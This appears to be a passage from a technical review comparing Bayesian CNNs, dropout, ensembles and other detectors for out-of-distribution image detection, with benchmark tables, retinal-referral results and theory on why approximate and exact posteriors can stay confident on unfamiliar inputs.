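Shen and colleagues also report false-positive rates, but these are hard to reconcile with their other figures. For the ordinary network and house numbers, the false-positive rate is 20.7% at a true-positive rate of 95%, which gives an average error of $(5 + 20.7)/2 \approx 12.9\%$. Under the usual definition, the detection error should be no higher than this, yet they list it as 18.8%. The AUROC is probably safer to use.

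The main OOD comparison excludes deep ensembles, which were tested only on in-distribution images. An ensemble of five ordinary networks reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for a single IVON network, and assigned higher probabilities to the correct labels. An ensemble of five IVON networks reached 94.4%. IVON had a lower calibration error than the ordinary ensemble, 0.8% compared with 1.4%.

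Mukhoti and colleagues' ensemble detected house numbers with an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 89.2% for IVON. But the ensemble's members were Wide-ResNets, which are far larger than IVON's ResNet-20, so we can't infer the value of ensembling from the difference.

### Retinal photographs from another country

In practice, a detector often has to decide which cases a person should review. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) tested this with networks that had to recognise, from photographs of the retina, diabetic eye disease that needs a specialist's attention. Band and colleagues referred the photographs with the highest predictive entropy to an imaginary expert and measured how well each network diagnosed the rest.

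They trained ResNet-50 networks on 35,126 photographs from the United States and tested them on more photographs from the same source and on 2,929 from India. The Indian photographs came from different patients and equipment and were noisier. Each Bayesian network used five weight samples, each ensemble had three members, and none of the networks in the main results was tuned on Indian photographs. The AUROC in this table measures how well the networks rank diseased eyes above healthy ones, not how well they detect OOD images.

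| Method | United States, none referred | India, none referred | India, 50% referred | India, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 87.4% | 92.2% | 80.1% | 55.4% |
| One mean-field network | 83.3% | 91.4% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% | 94.0% | 87.4% | 65.3% |
| Three ordinary networks | 90.3% | 94.2% | 91.2% | 67.4% |
| Three mean-field networks | 85.4% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

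The mean-field network is the worst choice by the first two columns alone, but its uncertainty is much more useful on the Indian photographs. Referring the half it is most uncertain about improves the AUROC on the rest, as it should. Referral lowers the AUROC for a single ordinary network, dropout and the ordinary ensemble, so some of their mistakes must be among their most confident predictions.

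The fall to 55.4% exaggerates how bad the ordinary network's diagnoses are, since its accuracy on the same photographs is still 85.4%. This can happen if most of the remaining eyes are healthy. For example, with 750 healthy eyes and 130 diseased ones, a network that labels them all healthy is 85% accurate but may rank them no better than chance. After 70% referral, the mean-field network is 92.7% accurate and the ordinary ensemble 90.1%. Few clinics would want experts to review 70% of photographs, though, and after 50% referral the two are about equally accurate.

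In a second test, Band and colleagues changed the severity of the disease instead of the country. They trained networks on eyes with at most moderate disease and tested them on 3,524 eyes with severe or more advanced disease. Monte Carlo dropout diagnosed every remaining eye correctly once about half had been referred, while an ordinary network needed a referral rate nearly 20 percentage points higher. The other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network. The mean-field network, which did well on the Indian photographs, gave low uncertainty to many severe cases that it missed.

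These opposite results make it difficult to recommend one method for medical images in general, and they show how much depends on the details of training. The radial posterior, which had worked well in Farquhar and colleagues' retina networks, was only 74.2% accurate on the American photographs here, where classifying every eye as not needing a referral would have been about 81% accurate.

Referral also differs from OOD detection because it rewards a model for being uncertain when its predictions are wrong, much as Guérin and colleagues recommend. A method that detects unfamiliar images well could rank quite differently on referral.

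### An ensemble at equal cost

A variational network outperformed a single ordinary network by the most when there were few training images and no pretraining. When trained on all of CIFAR-10 with a good optimiser, it scored two to three AUROC points higher. With pretrained weights, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and using variational inference in only the last layer sometimes made the uncertainty estimates worse.

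Whether a variational network beats an ensemble at equal cost depends on which cost the user wants to limit. Suppose a training step takes about as much computation per image as three forward passes, a common rule of thumb. Training a ResNet-20 on 50,000 images for 200 epochs then costs the equivalent of about 30 million forward passes. The totals for $N$ new images are:

- **five ordinary networks:** 150 million + $5N$
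- **one IVON network with 64 weight samples:** 30 million + $64N$

The IVON network uses less total compute than the ensemble for up to about two million scored images, and more after that. A hospital that scores a few thousand scans a year would never reach that point, but a factory camera that takes ten pictures a second would reach it in under three days. With only five weight samples, IVON would always use less compute, but its estimate of the disagreement would be much noisier.

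The retinal test comes closest to a comparison at equal compute. If mean-field training took almost three times as long as ordinary training, as it did for Farquhar and colleagues, one mean-field network took about as long to train as the ensemble of three, though it needed five forward passes to the ensemble's three. The mean-field network was better at selecting which Indian photographs to keep at high referral rates, but the ensemble gave better diagnoses without referral.

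None of these comparisons reports OOD detection AUROC for a variational network and an ensemble with the same training budget. The broader evidence on accuracy and calibration favours ensembles, but they usually had more training. A direct test would train five ordinary networks for 200 epochs each and one variational network for 1,000, then use five forward passes per image for each method. If the variational network still did worse, less training would no longer be a good explanation.

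## Inputs that resemble the training data

IVON beat an ordinary network in tests on house numbers and flowers, which look little like CIFAR-10's ten classes. CIFAR-100 is a harder test. According to *OpenOOD v1.5*, both CIFAR datasets come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so their pictures have much the same style and differ mainly in what they show. Many of the classes are also related. For example, CIFAR-10 has cars and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has buses, tractors and pickup trucks. In the *Logit Disagreement* tests described earlier, the three scores Raina compared missed between 44.4% and 53.5% of CIFAR-100 images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

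### How a bus becomes a truck

Suppose a Bayesian CNN trained on CIFAR-10 receives a clear photograph of a bus. Its early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, which are as common in the photograph as in the training images. Later filters combine these into larger patterns, such as wheels and box-shaped bodies. The last layer multiplies the strength of each pattern by a weight for each class.

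The numbers below are invented and cover only two of the ten classes. In this example, one filter happens to respond to rows of windows, although the network never needed that response to recognise trucks during training.

| Pattern | Strength in a truck | Strength in a bus | Strength in a house number | Mean weight for "truck" | Mean weight for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
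| Box-shaped body | 2 | 2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Row of windows | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the mean weights, the truck and the bus both get logits of 7 for "truck" and 1 for "car", which give "truck" a probability of 99.8%. The house number gets logits of 1.05 and 0.15, so its probability of "truck" is only 71%, and predictive entropy can flag it.

Weight samples vary around these means. Suppose the weights for wheels and bodies have a standard deviation of 0.05, because the labels constrain them, and the weights for windows keep the prior's standard deviation of 0.1. The lead of "truck" over "car" then has a standard deviation of 0.2 for the truck and 0.47 for the bus. The samples disagree more about the bus, which is the unfamiliar vehicle, as the disagreement hypothesis predicts. But in 95% of them, "truck" leads "car" by between 5.1 and 6.9 for the bus, so nearly every sample gives "truck"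 a probability above 99%.

With two classes and small spreads, mutual information is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)$ times the variance of the lead, which gives 0.0003 nats for the bus. A real truck with a less distinct body, at strength 1.3 instead of 2, gets about the same value, so any threshold on mutual information that flags the bus would also flag the truck.

The samples agree because any weights that recognise trucks well must respond to features of trucks, and buses share most of those features. Samples that relied on different parts of a truck, such as the cab or the cargo box, might disagree about a bus. But samples from a mean-field Gaussian lie around a single solution, so they are likely to rely on the same parts.

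### Near and far results for ordinary networks

*OpenOOD* (2022) calls images near-OOD if they differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD if they also differ obviously in style. Under this definition, images of clothing are near-OOD for a network trained on MNIST digits because the backgrounds are similar, even though people can easily tell clothing from digits.

*OpenOOD v1.5* tested detectors on larger datasets and averaged the CIFAR and ImageNet-200 results over three training runs. This table gives AUROCs for the maximum softmax probability and for outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain about a separate set of unfamiliar images.

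| Trained on | Softmax, near | Softmax, far | Outlier exposure, near | Outlier exposure, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% | 88.3% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 90.1% | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.0% | 85.2% | – | – |

Near-OOD images are usually harder to detect than far-OOD images, but not for the CIFAR-100 networks, whose far-OOD images were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The ImageNet comparison is partly circular because the benchmark's test sets were divided into near and far by how badly detectors performed on them. They were divided this way because it is difficult to say which other classes are close to ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes.

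Progress has also been slower on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images. ASH, a method that removes many of a network's activations before computing its logits, raised the AUROC on the full ImageNet from 85.2% to 95.7% for far-OOD images, but only from 76.0% to 78.2% for near-OOD images.

None of the 34 methods in the main results uses variational inference or Monte Carlo dropout. The figures therefore provide baselines for a Bayesian CNN but don't show how well one would perform.

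### Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Before testing adversarial noise, Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared an ordinary WideResNet with four alternatives based on the same 28-layer design: Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG (which Shen and colleagues compared with IVON), a Dirichlet prior network (DPN) and a joint energy model. Only Monte Carlo dropout is a variational method. The DPN predicts a distribution over class probabilities and needs a second dataset of outliers during training. The joint energy model, which reinterprets the classifier as a model of the images themselves, mostly did worse than the ordinary network, probably because its settings were hard to tune.

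These are the AUROCs with entropy as the score:

| Trained on | OOD images | Ordinary | Monte Carlo dropout | SWAG | DPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.3% | 89.9% | 91.9% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 89.7% | 96.3% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bedrooms | 88.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.3% | 80.7% | 84.9% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.5% | 85.6% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
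| CIFAR-100 | Bedrooms | 77.2% | 76.6% | 87.2% | 86.4% |

Dropout helped on near-OOD images, but less than on house numbers. For the CIFAR-10 network, the share of pairs in the wrong order fell from 10.3% to 3.8% with house numbers and from 13.7% to 10.1% with CIFAR-100. SWAG showed the same pattern. Part of the gain may come from better classification, since dropout raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.1% to 96.2%. The table has no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

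Mitros and colleagues conclude that detection suffers when the two datasets overlap even slightly. The bedroom images provide support for this that they do not mention. CIFAR-100 has classes for beds, chairs and wardrobes, so many of the bedroom images contain objects from the training classes. CIFAR-100 and the bedrooms are also the only pair in the benchmark on which dropout did worse than the ordinary network.

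They also suggest that outlier exposure may not help when the classes overlap. Their evidence is that the DPN trained with CIFAR-100 as its outliers detected CIFAR-100 slightly less well than the ordinary network did. But according to a footnote, this training run diverged, and the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 88.1%. The result is therefore weak evidence against outlier exposure, which raised the near-OOD AUROC by almost seven points in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The outlier images in that test came from 597 classes chosen to exclude anything relevant to CIFAR.

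### Withholding some classes from training

Near-OOD images can also come from the same dataset as the training images. In open-set recognition, experimenters train a network on some of a dataset's classes and test it on all of them. The network has to classify images from the known classes and reject the rest. The known and unknown images have the same origin and style.

McDougall, Rauchas and Rafe (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Agnostophilic Approaches*, tried this with variational networks on digits, clothing, Japanese characters and CIFAR-10. They measured the difficulty of a test by its openness:

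$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2C_T}{C_R + C_E}}$$

Here $C_T$ is the number of training classes, $C_R$ the number the network should recognise, and $C_E$ the number in the test. Training on seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives an openness of $1 - \sqrt{14/17} \approx 9\%$, and training on five gives 18%. Openness depends only on the number of classes, not on what they look like, so withholding trucks while keeping cars gives the same openness as withholding frogs.

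The detector flags an image when the network's confidence falls below a threshold, such as 70% on CIFAR-10. For an image of a ship, a class absent from the training data, the probability of every known class stayed below 0.6 across the weight samples. The F1 score averaged 0.86 and stayed at about 0.85 or higher as openness increased, even above 14%. The text gives the total fall as 0.4, which is impossible with scores this high, so the correct figure is probably 0.04.

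These scores are likely optimistic. McDougall and colleagues chose the network's layers by comparing its confidence on known and unknown classes, so the unknown classes influenced the design. They compared their results only with published figures for other methods. Some came from the same datasets, such as MNIST and CIFAR, but none came from an ordinary network trained and tested on the same selection of classes, so nobody can tell how much the Bayesian part contributed.

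An early network trained on a clothing dataset that included sandals labelled handwritten fives, which it had never seen, as sandals. Both have similar lines around large empty areas. After the layers were changed, the highest probability for one of these fives was only about 0.5. Whether an input is "near" the training data therefore depends on which patterns the network responds to, and these can differ from what a person would consider similar.

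McDougall and colleagues treat unknown images as heavily corrupted versions of known ones. This description may fit images that activate the known patterns only weakly, like the house number in the example above, but it does not fit a sharp photograph of a bus, which activates the truck patterns fully.

### Where a new class begins

Some near-OOD misses are arguably correct. CIFAR-10's truck class contains only large trucks, so a pickup truck from CIFAR-100 counts as OOD, and accepting it as a truck counts as an error. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give similar cases from ImageNet. Some labels mean almost the same thing ("African elephant" and "African bush elephant"), some include others ("food" and "corn"), and some leave out an object in the image, such as the T-shirt an athlete is wearing when "T-shirt" is a training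 class.

Removing such images by hand helps. *OpenOOD v1.5* removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR. Long and colleagues object that this is laborious and subjective. They also think it misses the main difficulty, which they compare to the sorites paradox. No particular degree of difference turns a familiar image into an unfamiliar one, just as removing no single grain turns a heap of sand into something other than a heap.

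They therefore measure how different each image is:

1. Compute the image's features with CLIP, a large network that represents pictures and text in a common space.
2. Split the features into a part for content and a part for style. They learned the split from text, where it is easy to change the object and the style separately.
3. Measure the distance of each part to the tenth-nearest ImageNet training image.
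4. Sort 11.6 million test images into eight levels of difference in content and eight in style.

The split works reasonably well. The content part alone classified 67.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 70.1% for the complete features and 7.3% for the style part.

Long and colleagues then tested eight detectors on an ordinary ResNet-50. For the maximum softmax probability, the AUROC rose by about 5.6 points per level of content, or 39 points from the most similar images to the least similar. A benchmark's overall AUROC therefore depends heavily on its mix of images. If a detector's AUROC is 55% on the most similar images and 94% on the least similar, it is 74.5% on an equal mix of the two and 90.1% when nine tenths of the images are the least similar ones.

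CLIP is an imperfect measure of similarity because it may score two images as similar when a particular user needs to tell them apart. A nearest-neighbour detector responded most strongly to content, perhaps because it works much like the CLIP-based measure. None of the eight detectors was Bayesian, although the method could be used to test Bayesian ones.

Near-OOD detection is still meaningful despite the sorites argument, because some cases are clear. A million grains of sand are a heap, and a bus is clearly different from a large truck for a company that charges them different tolls. The labels of two research datasets cannot settle the doubtful cases, so the user has to decide which confusions would do harm and then measure the miss rate on those.

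### Familiar classes under changed conditions

A photograph of a dog in fog is unfamiliar in another way, because "dog" is still the right label. *OpenOOD v1.5* tests detectors on such images by expanding the in-distribution set to include distorted photographs, artistic versions such as drawings, and newly collected photographs of the ImageNet classes. Flagging any of these images as out-of-distribution counts as a false alarm.

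Most detectors then lost more than ten points of near-OOD AUROC. For maximum softmax probability, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups of classes, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. A strong change of style can also be enough to make a detector flag an image. When Long and colleagues tested generated pictures, many detectors flagged those in extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, more easily.

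Whether these alarms are a fault depends on the detector's purpose. *OpenOOD v1.5* argues that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog something new. But the classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 54.4% once the changed images were included, so someone trying to prevent errors would welcome many of the alarms.

Disagreement between weight samples cannot distinguish a distorted image of a dog from an image of a new animal, because both can cause it. A user who doesn't want foggy images flagged can include some in the set used to choose the threshold, but the detector will then miss more new classes. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 for ordinary images, 1 for foggy images and 2 for images of new classes. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images also flags 26% of foggy images and misses 36% of new-class images.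 A threshold that flags 5% of an equal mix of ordinary and foggy images misses 63% of new-class images.

### Better features or Bayesian inference

Outlier exposure helps most when the training outliers resemble the test images. For the CIFAR-100 networks, it added 8.0 points on near-OOD data and 3.6 on far-OOD data, probably because one of the near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet, resembles those outliers. With 200 ImageNet classes, it added 1.5 points on near-OOD data and lowered the far-OOD result by 1.1 points.

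Larger or more accurate networks are not reliably better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Two vision transformers, which are not convolutional, classified about 81% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 76% for a ResNet-50, but had no clear advantage in detection. Training on artificially altered images did improve detection. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each picture, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 78.2% to 82.2%.

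Pretraining on a very large image collection is more promising. A classifier built on fixed features from DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, detected both near-OOD and far-OOD images better than an ordinary ImageNet network of the same design. CLIP clearly helped only on far-OOD images. Neither model uses a distribution over weights, so better features can improve near-OOD detection without Bayesian inference.

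Measuring what Bayesian inference adds requires two networks that start from the same features, as Raina and Schmah's pretrained ResNet18 networks did. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network's softmax entropy had an AUROC of 82.7%, and the Bayesian network's predictive entropy had 83.4%. With the maximum logit, the ordinary network had 82.8% and the Bayesian network 84.8%. These gains are small, and the Bayesian network was also slightly more accurate. Its mutual information had an AUROC of only 78.4%.

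Pretraining can help a network learn patterns that it would not learn from CIFAR-10 alone. ImageNet includes several kinds of bus, so a pretrained network may already respond to rows of windows. In the example above, this would separate the bus from the trucks in feature space even though the logits stayed the same, and a detector based on feature distances could use that separation. However, such detectors are not dependable. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a nearest-neighbour detector scored higher than the maximum softmax probability on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 (90.6% against 88.0%) but lower on the full ImageNet (71.1% against 76.0%). And if the pretraining data included thousands of buses, success at detecting buses is weak evidence that the network would detect a vehicle that appears in neither dataset.

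## Why uncertainty can stay low on unfamiliar inputs

Networks sampled from the fitted Gaussians can make similar predictions for an image even if it looks nothing like the training data. One possible reason is that the Gaussians leave out networks in the exact posterior that would predict something different. The other is that nearly all the networks in the exact posterior make similar predictions too. A better approximation helps only in the first case. In the second, the user has to change the prior, the architecture or the training data.

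### Overconfidence between two clusters

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that common approximations can be overconfident between two clusters of training data. Their networks predict a number $f(x)$, so uncertainty is the variance of $f(x)$ across weight samples. The theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and an independent Gaussian for each weight. For a point $r$ on the straight line between $p$ and $q$, it states that

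$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)] \le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)] + \mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The line passes through the origin, and $r$ is closer to the origin than $p$ and $q$ are.
- The line crosses a plane $x_d = 0$ at right angles, and $r$ is closer to that plane than $p$ and $q$ are.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at $p$ and $q$, it can be at most 0.14 at $r$. For Monte Carlo dropout in the same kind of network, with no dropout on the inputs, the variance is a convex function of $x$. With the same values at $p$ and $q$, the standard deviation therefore cannot exceed 0.1 anywhere between them. These limits hold for every setting of the approximate posterior, so changing the prior or optimiser cannot remove them.

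The limits come from treating the output weights as independent. With the first layer fixed, the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Each squared term is convex, so their sum cannot have a bump in the middle.

Correlated weights can produce such a bump. For example, suppose three hidden units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, and their output weights are $s$, $-2s$ and $s$, where $s$ is random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The output is a tent-shaped function of height $s$ that reaches zero at −1 and 1, so its variance is 0 at those two points and 1 halfway between them. If the three weights keep the same standard deviations but vary independently, the variances at −1, 0 and 1 are 0,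 1 and 8, so there is no bump.

Foong and colleagues tested whether the exact posterior gives higher uncertainty between clusters of data than near them. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples from the exact posterior if it runs long enough, and a Gaussian process, the distribution over functions that a Bayesian network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. On a dataset with two clusters, HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost identical predictions, which were much less certain between the clusters than near them. Predictions from mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

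*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that mean-field inference can give low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. The linearised Laplace approximation, a much older method that treats the network as linear around its trained weights, did far better.

### What a second hidden layer changes

With a second hidden layer, a network can produce the tent without correlated weights. One unit in that layer computes the tent with nearly fixed weights, and a single random output weight $s$ multiplies the result. Foong and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that mean-field and dropout networks with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance on a bounded region. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) prove a stronger result for mean-field regression networks in *Liberty or Depth*. Under mild conditions and with enough units, these networks can match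 the whole distribution of predictions at each input.

However, training may not find these solutions. A nearly fixed weight has a large divergence from the prior, about 4.1 nats when its mean is 0, its standard deviation is 0.001 and the prior's standard deviation is 0.1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their construction might have a very low ELBO. Foong and colleagues started from approximate posteriors that already had the right uncertainty between the clusters. Maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty, so the objective is at least part of the cause. In deeper networks trained in the usual way, the standard deviation between the clusters was often about ten times too small.

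*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a more favorable example, in which a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units shows significant uncertainty between the clusters, although less than HMC does. The benefit of depth therefore probably depends on the data and the prior.

Farquhar and colleagues also fitted Gaussians with and without correlations to HMC samples from networks of about 1,000 parameters. Ignoring the correlations did a lot of harm in shallow networks and very little in deeper ones. For large networks, they compared published ImageNet results. A ResNet-152 trained with SWAG was slightly less accurate with correlated weights than with independent ones (79.1% versus 80.0%), but its calibration error was about half as large (2.8% versus 5.7%). These tests used familiar images, so they do not show that the weight samples disagree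 enough about unfamiliar ones.

Foong and colleagues' active-learning experiment is closer to a test of detection, because it depends on identifying unexplored regions. The data describe a ship's propulsion system, with 14 measurements per example. Each model started with five labelled examples and chose 50 more, always taking the one whose prediction had the highest variance. The table gives the final prediction error; always predicting the average would score about 1.

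| Model | One hidden layer, chosen by variance | One hidden layer, chosen at random | Four hidden layers, chosen by variance | Four hidden layers, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

As the theorem would suggest, the shallow mean-field network never chose examples from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, choosing examples by the network's uncertainty was no longer worse than choosing them at random, but it was hardly better.

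None of the theorems covers convolutional classifiers, and a photograph seldom lies on a straight line between two training photographs. For images, the missing rise in uncertainty between training points is therefore better seen as a warning about mean-field inference than as a prediction of which images a detector will miss.

### When the exact posterior is certain

Even exact inference can leave almost no uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning give an example with only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, that make different predictions for every input. Suppose $g$ gives each observed label a probability of 0.9 and $h$ gives it 0.1. If they start out equally likely, three labels make $g$ 729 times as likely as $h$. With so little weight on $h$, its disagreement with $g$ adds almost no uncertainty to any prediction, even far from the three labelled inputs.

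A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but the functions that fit the training data must still differ on unfamiliar inputs for uncertainty to be high there. Whether they do depends on the prior over functions, which comes from the architecture and the prior over weights together.

For some priors, there is a good reason to expect high uncertainty away from the data. A Gaussian process has a kernel $k(x, x')$, the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on the distance between them:

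$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

After training on $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x_*)] = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on $x_*$ and the training inputs. The first term is always 1. The sum resembles a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each training point and adds the bumps up, so D'Angelo and Henning describe the variance loosely as a constant minus the density $p(x)$.

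With $\ell = 1$, one training point and a noise variance of 0.02, the variance is 0.02 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1, and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. The variance corresponds only roughly to density, because a second training point at the same place would double the density estimate but lower the variance there only from 0.02 to 0.01. The variance mostly reflects whether any data are nearby, which is still useful for detection.

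The argument fails for a ReLU network because its prior variance grows with the length of $x$, and its kernel depends on the lengths of the two inputs and the angle between them, not just on the distance between them. The next table applies the formulas to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, weight and bias variances of 1, and two noise-free training points at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). All three new inputs are 2.83 from the nearest training point.

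| New input | Standard deviation, RBF kernel | Standard deviation, ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| (4, 4) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| (0, 4) | 1.00 | 1.31 |

Both standard deviations are zero at the training points. The ReLU network is therefore less certain between the clusters than at them, as Foong and colleagues found for exact inference. But its uncertainty also varies by a factor of more than two among inputs equally far from the data. The two papers are compatible because mean-field inference can lose uncertainty that the exact posterior has, and even the exact posterior's uncertainty can be a poor measure of distance from the data.

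D'Angelo and Henning used HMC to check whether the problem also occurs at finite width. Networks of moderate width had much the same pattern of uncertainty as the corresponding Gaussian processes. On data arranged in two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not show high uncertainty at the centre or between the rings. In classification with two inputs, posterior samples of a ReLU network with five hidden units also disagreed little in some regions without training data. Networks with cosine or RBF units behaved more like the RBF kernel.

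### Digits and clothing

The same authors applied exact inference to real images by splitting MNIST into five pairs of digits, such as 0 and 1. They treated each pair as a regression problem with the labels −1 and 1, and trained on 1,000 images. With an infinitely wide ReLU network, uncertainty was much higher for one familiar test digit than for one image of clothing. In two-dimensional slices through the space of images, the points of lowest uncertainty barely looked like digits.

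Those are extreme cases, however. The average AUROCs were:

| Kernel | Other digits as OOD | Clothing as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, $\ell = 1$ | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF, $\ell = 5$ | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The ReLU network, which has no theoretical link to density, detected clothing images better than either RBF kernel. D'Angelo and Henning explain that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity between images. If the length scale $\ell$ is small, many familiar test digits are too far from any training digit to have low uncertainty, but if it is large, some clothing images are close enough to have low uncertainty too.

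This weakens the case for applying the results with two inputs to images. The narrower claim that exact inference does not guarantee detection still stands. The non-digit images with low uncertainty support that claim, and an average over one clothing dataset would not reveal them.

### A pattern that continues

Good generalisation can also conflict with detection. D'Angelo and Henning fitted Gaussian processes to 35 points from a sine wave, with inputs between 0 and 12.5. With an RBF kernel, uncertainty rose outside that range. With a periodic kernel, which encodes the repeating pattern, the average test error fell from 0.029 to 0.014. But uncertainty stayed low far outside the range, so it could not be used to detect that an input of 50 was new.

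Whether this confidence is a failure depends on the model's purpose. If the wave continues, the confident prediction is correct, and the low uncertainty is a problem only for a user who wants to know when an input is unfamiliar. Convolution builds in a similar assumption about position, so a network trained on centred objects may be confident about an object near the edge. That is usually useful in a classifier, but not in a system meant to detect that a camera has moved.

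### Near-exact posteriors for photographs

Exact inference is impossible for a realistic CNN, but *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* comes unusually close. It describes HMC sampling from the posterior of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, which took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training. The detectors had these AUROCs:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
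|---|---|---|
| HMC | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| ODIN | 85.8% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.2% | 99.1% |

ODIN rescales an ordinary network's logits and slightly alters the image before scoring it. The Mahalanobis method scores an image by how far its features are from those of the training classes. Both did much better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on images of house numbers, with a tiny fraction of the computation.

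An inaccurate posterior is unlikely to be the whole reason Bayesian CNNs miss unfamiliar images. However, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) results used the highest averaged class probability as the score rather than mutual information, and the samples may still have missed parts of the posterior. Separate runs agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some individual weights differed greatly between runs.

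A Bayesian network sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) did worse than an ordinary network on distorted photographs of familiar classes. It was over five percentage points more accurate on clean images, but its accuracy on the most heavily pixelated ones was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

### A pixel that is always black

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the loss of accuracy to weights that the training data do not constrain. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, with a value of zero. In a fully connected network, each weight $w$ attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights $v$, the posterior is

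$$p(w, v \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D} \mid v)\,p(v)\,p(w)$$

The factor for $w$ is still the prior, however many digits the network has seen.

A white frame around a digit would set 100 of these pixels to 1. With a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the frame adds a random amount with standard deviation $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ to the input of every hidden unit. These amounts differ between weight samples, which scatters the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues prove that, in a ReLU network, a large enough pixel value normally makes a weight sample's predicted class depend on its random weights rather than on the rest of the image.

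This scatter is ideal for a detector that uses mutual information, but it harms a classifier, because the digit inside the frame is still legible. In an ordinary network, weight decay pushes the same weights to zero. The network classifies the digit correctly, but its output cannot show that there is a frame, and neither can the output of an ensemble of such networks.

The effect helps detection only if an unfamiliar image differs from the training data in ways that activate unconstrained weights. A coat that fills the picture does this, but a printed letter with a black border might not. Scatter is also unwelcome if the user wants to flag only new classes. Izmailov and colleagues argue that Bayesian networks can detect unfamiliar images without losing accuracy, since deep ensembles do better than single networks at both.

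Izmailov and colleagues report that variational networks are less vulnerable to such changes than networks sampled with HMC. A permanently black pixel does not explain the difference, because a fully trained mean-field posterior would also leave the weights attached to that pixel at the prior. If the spreads of these weights instead stay near 0.0067, their starting value in the LeNet-5 recipe, the frame adds noise of only 0.067. Unfinished training can therefore make a network more robust but less useful as a detector.

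### Correlated pixels and convolutional filters

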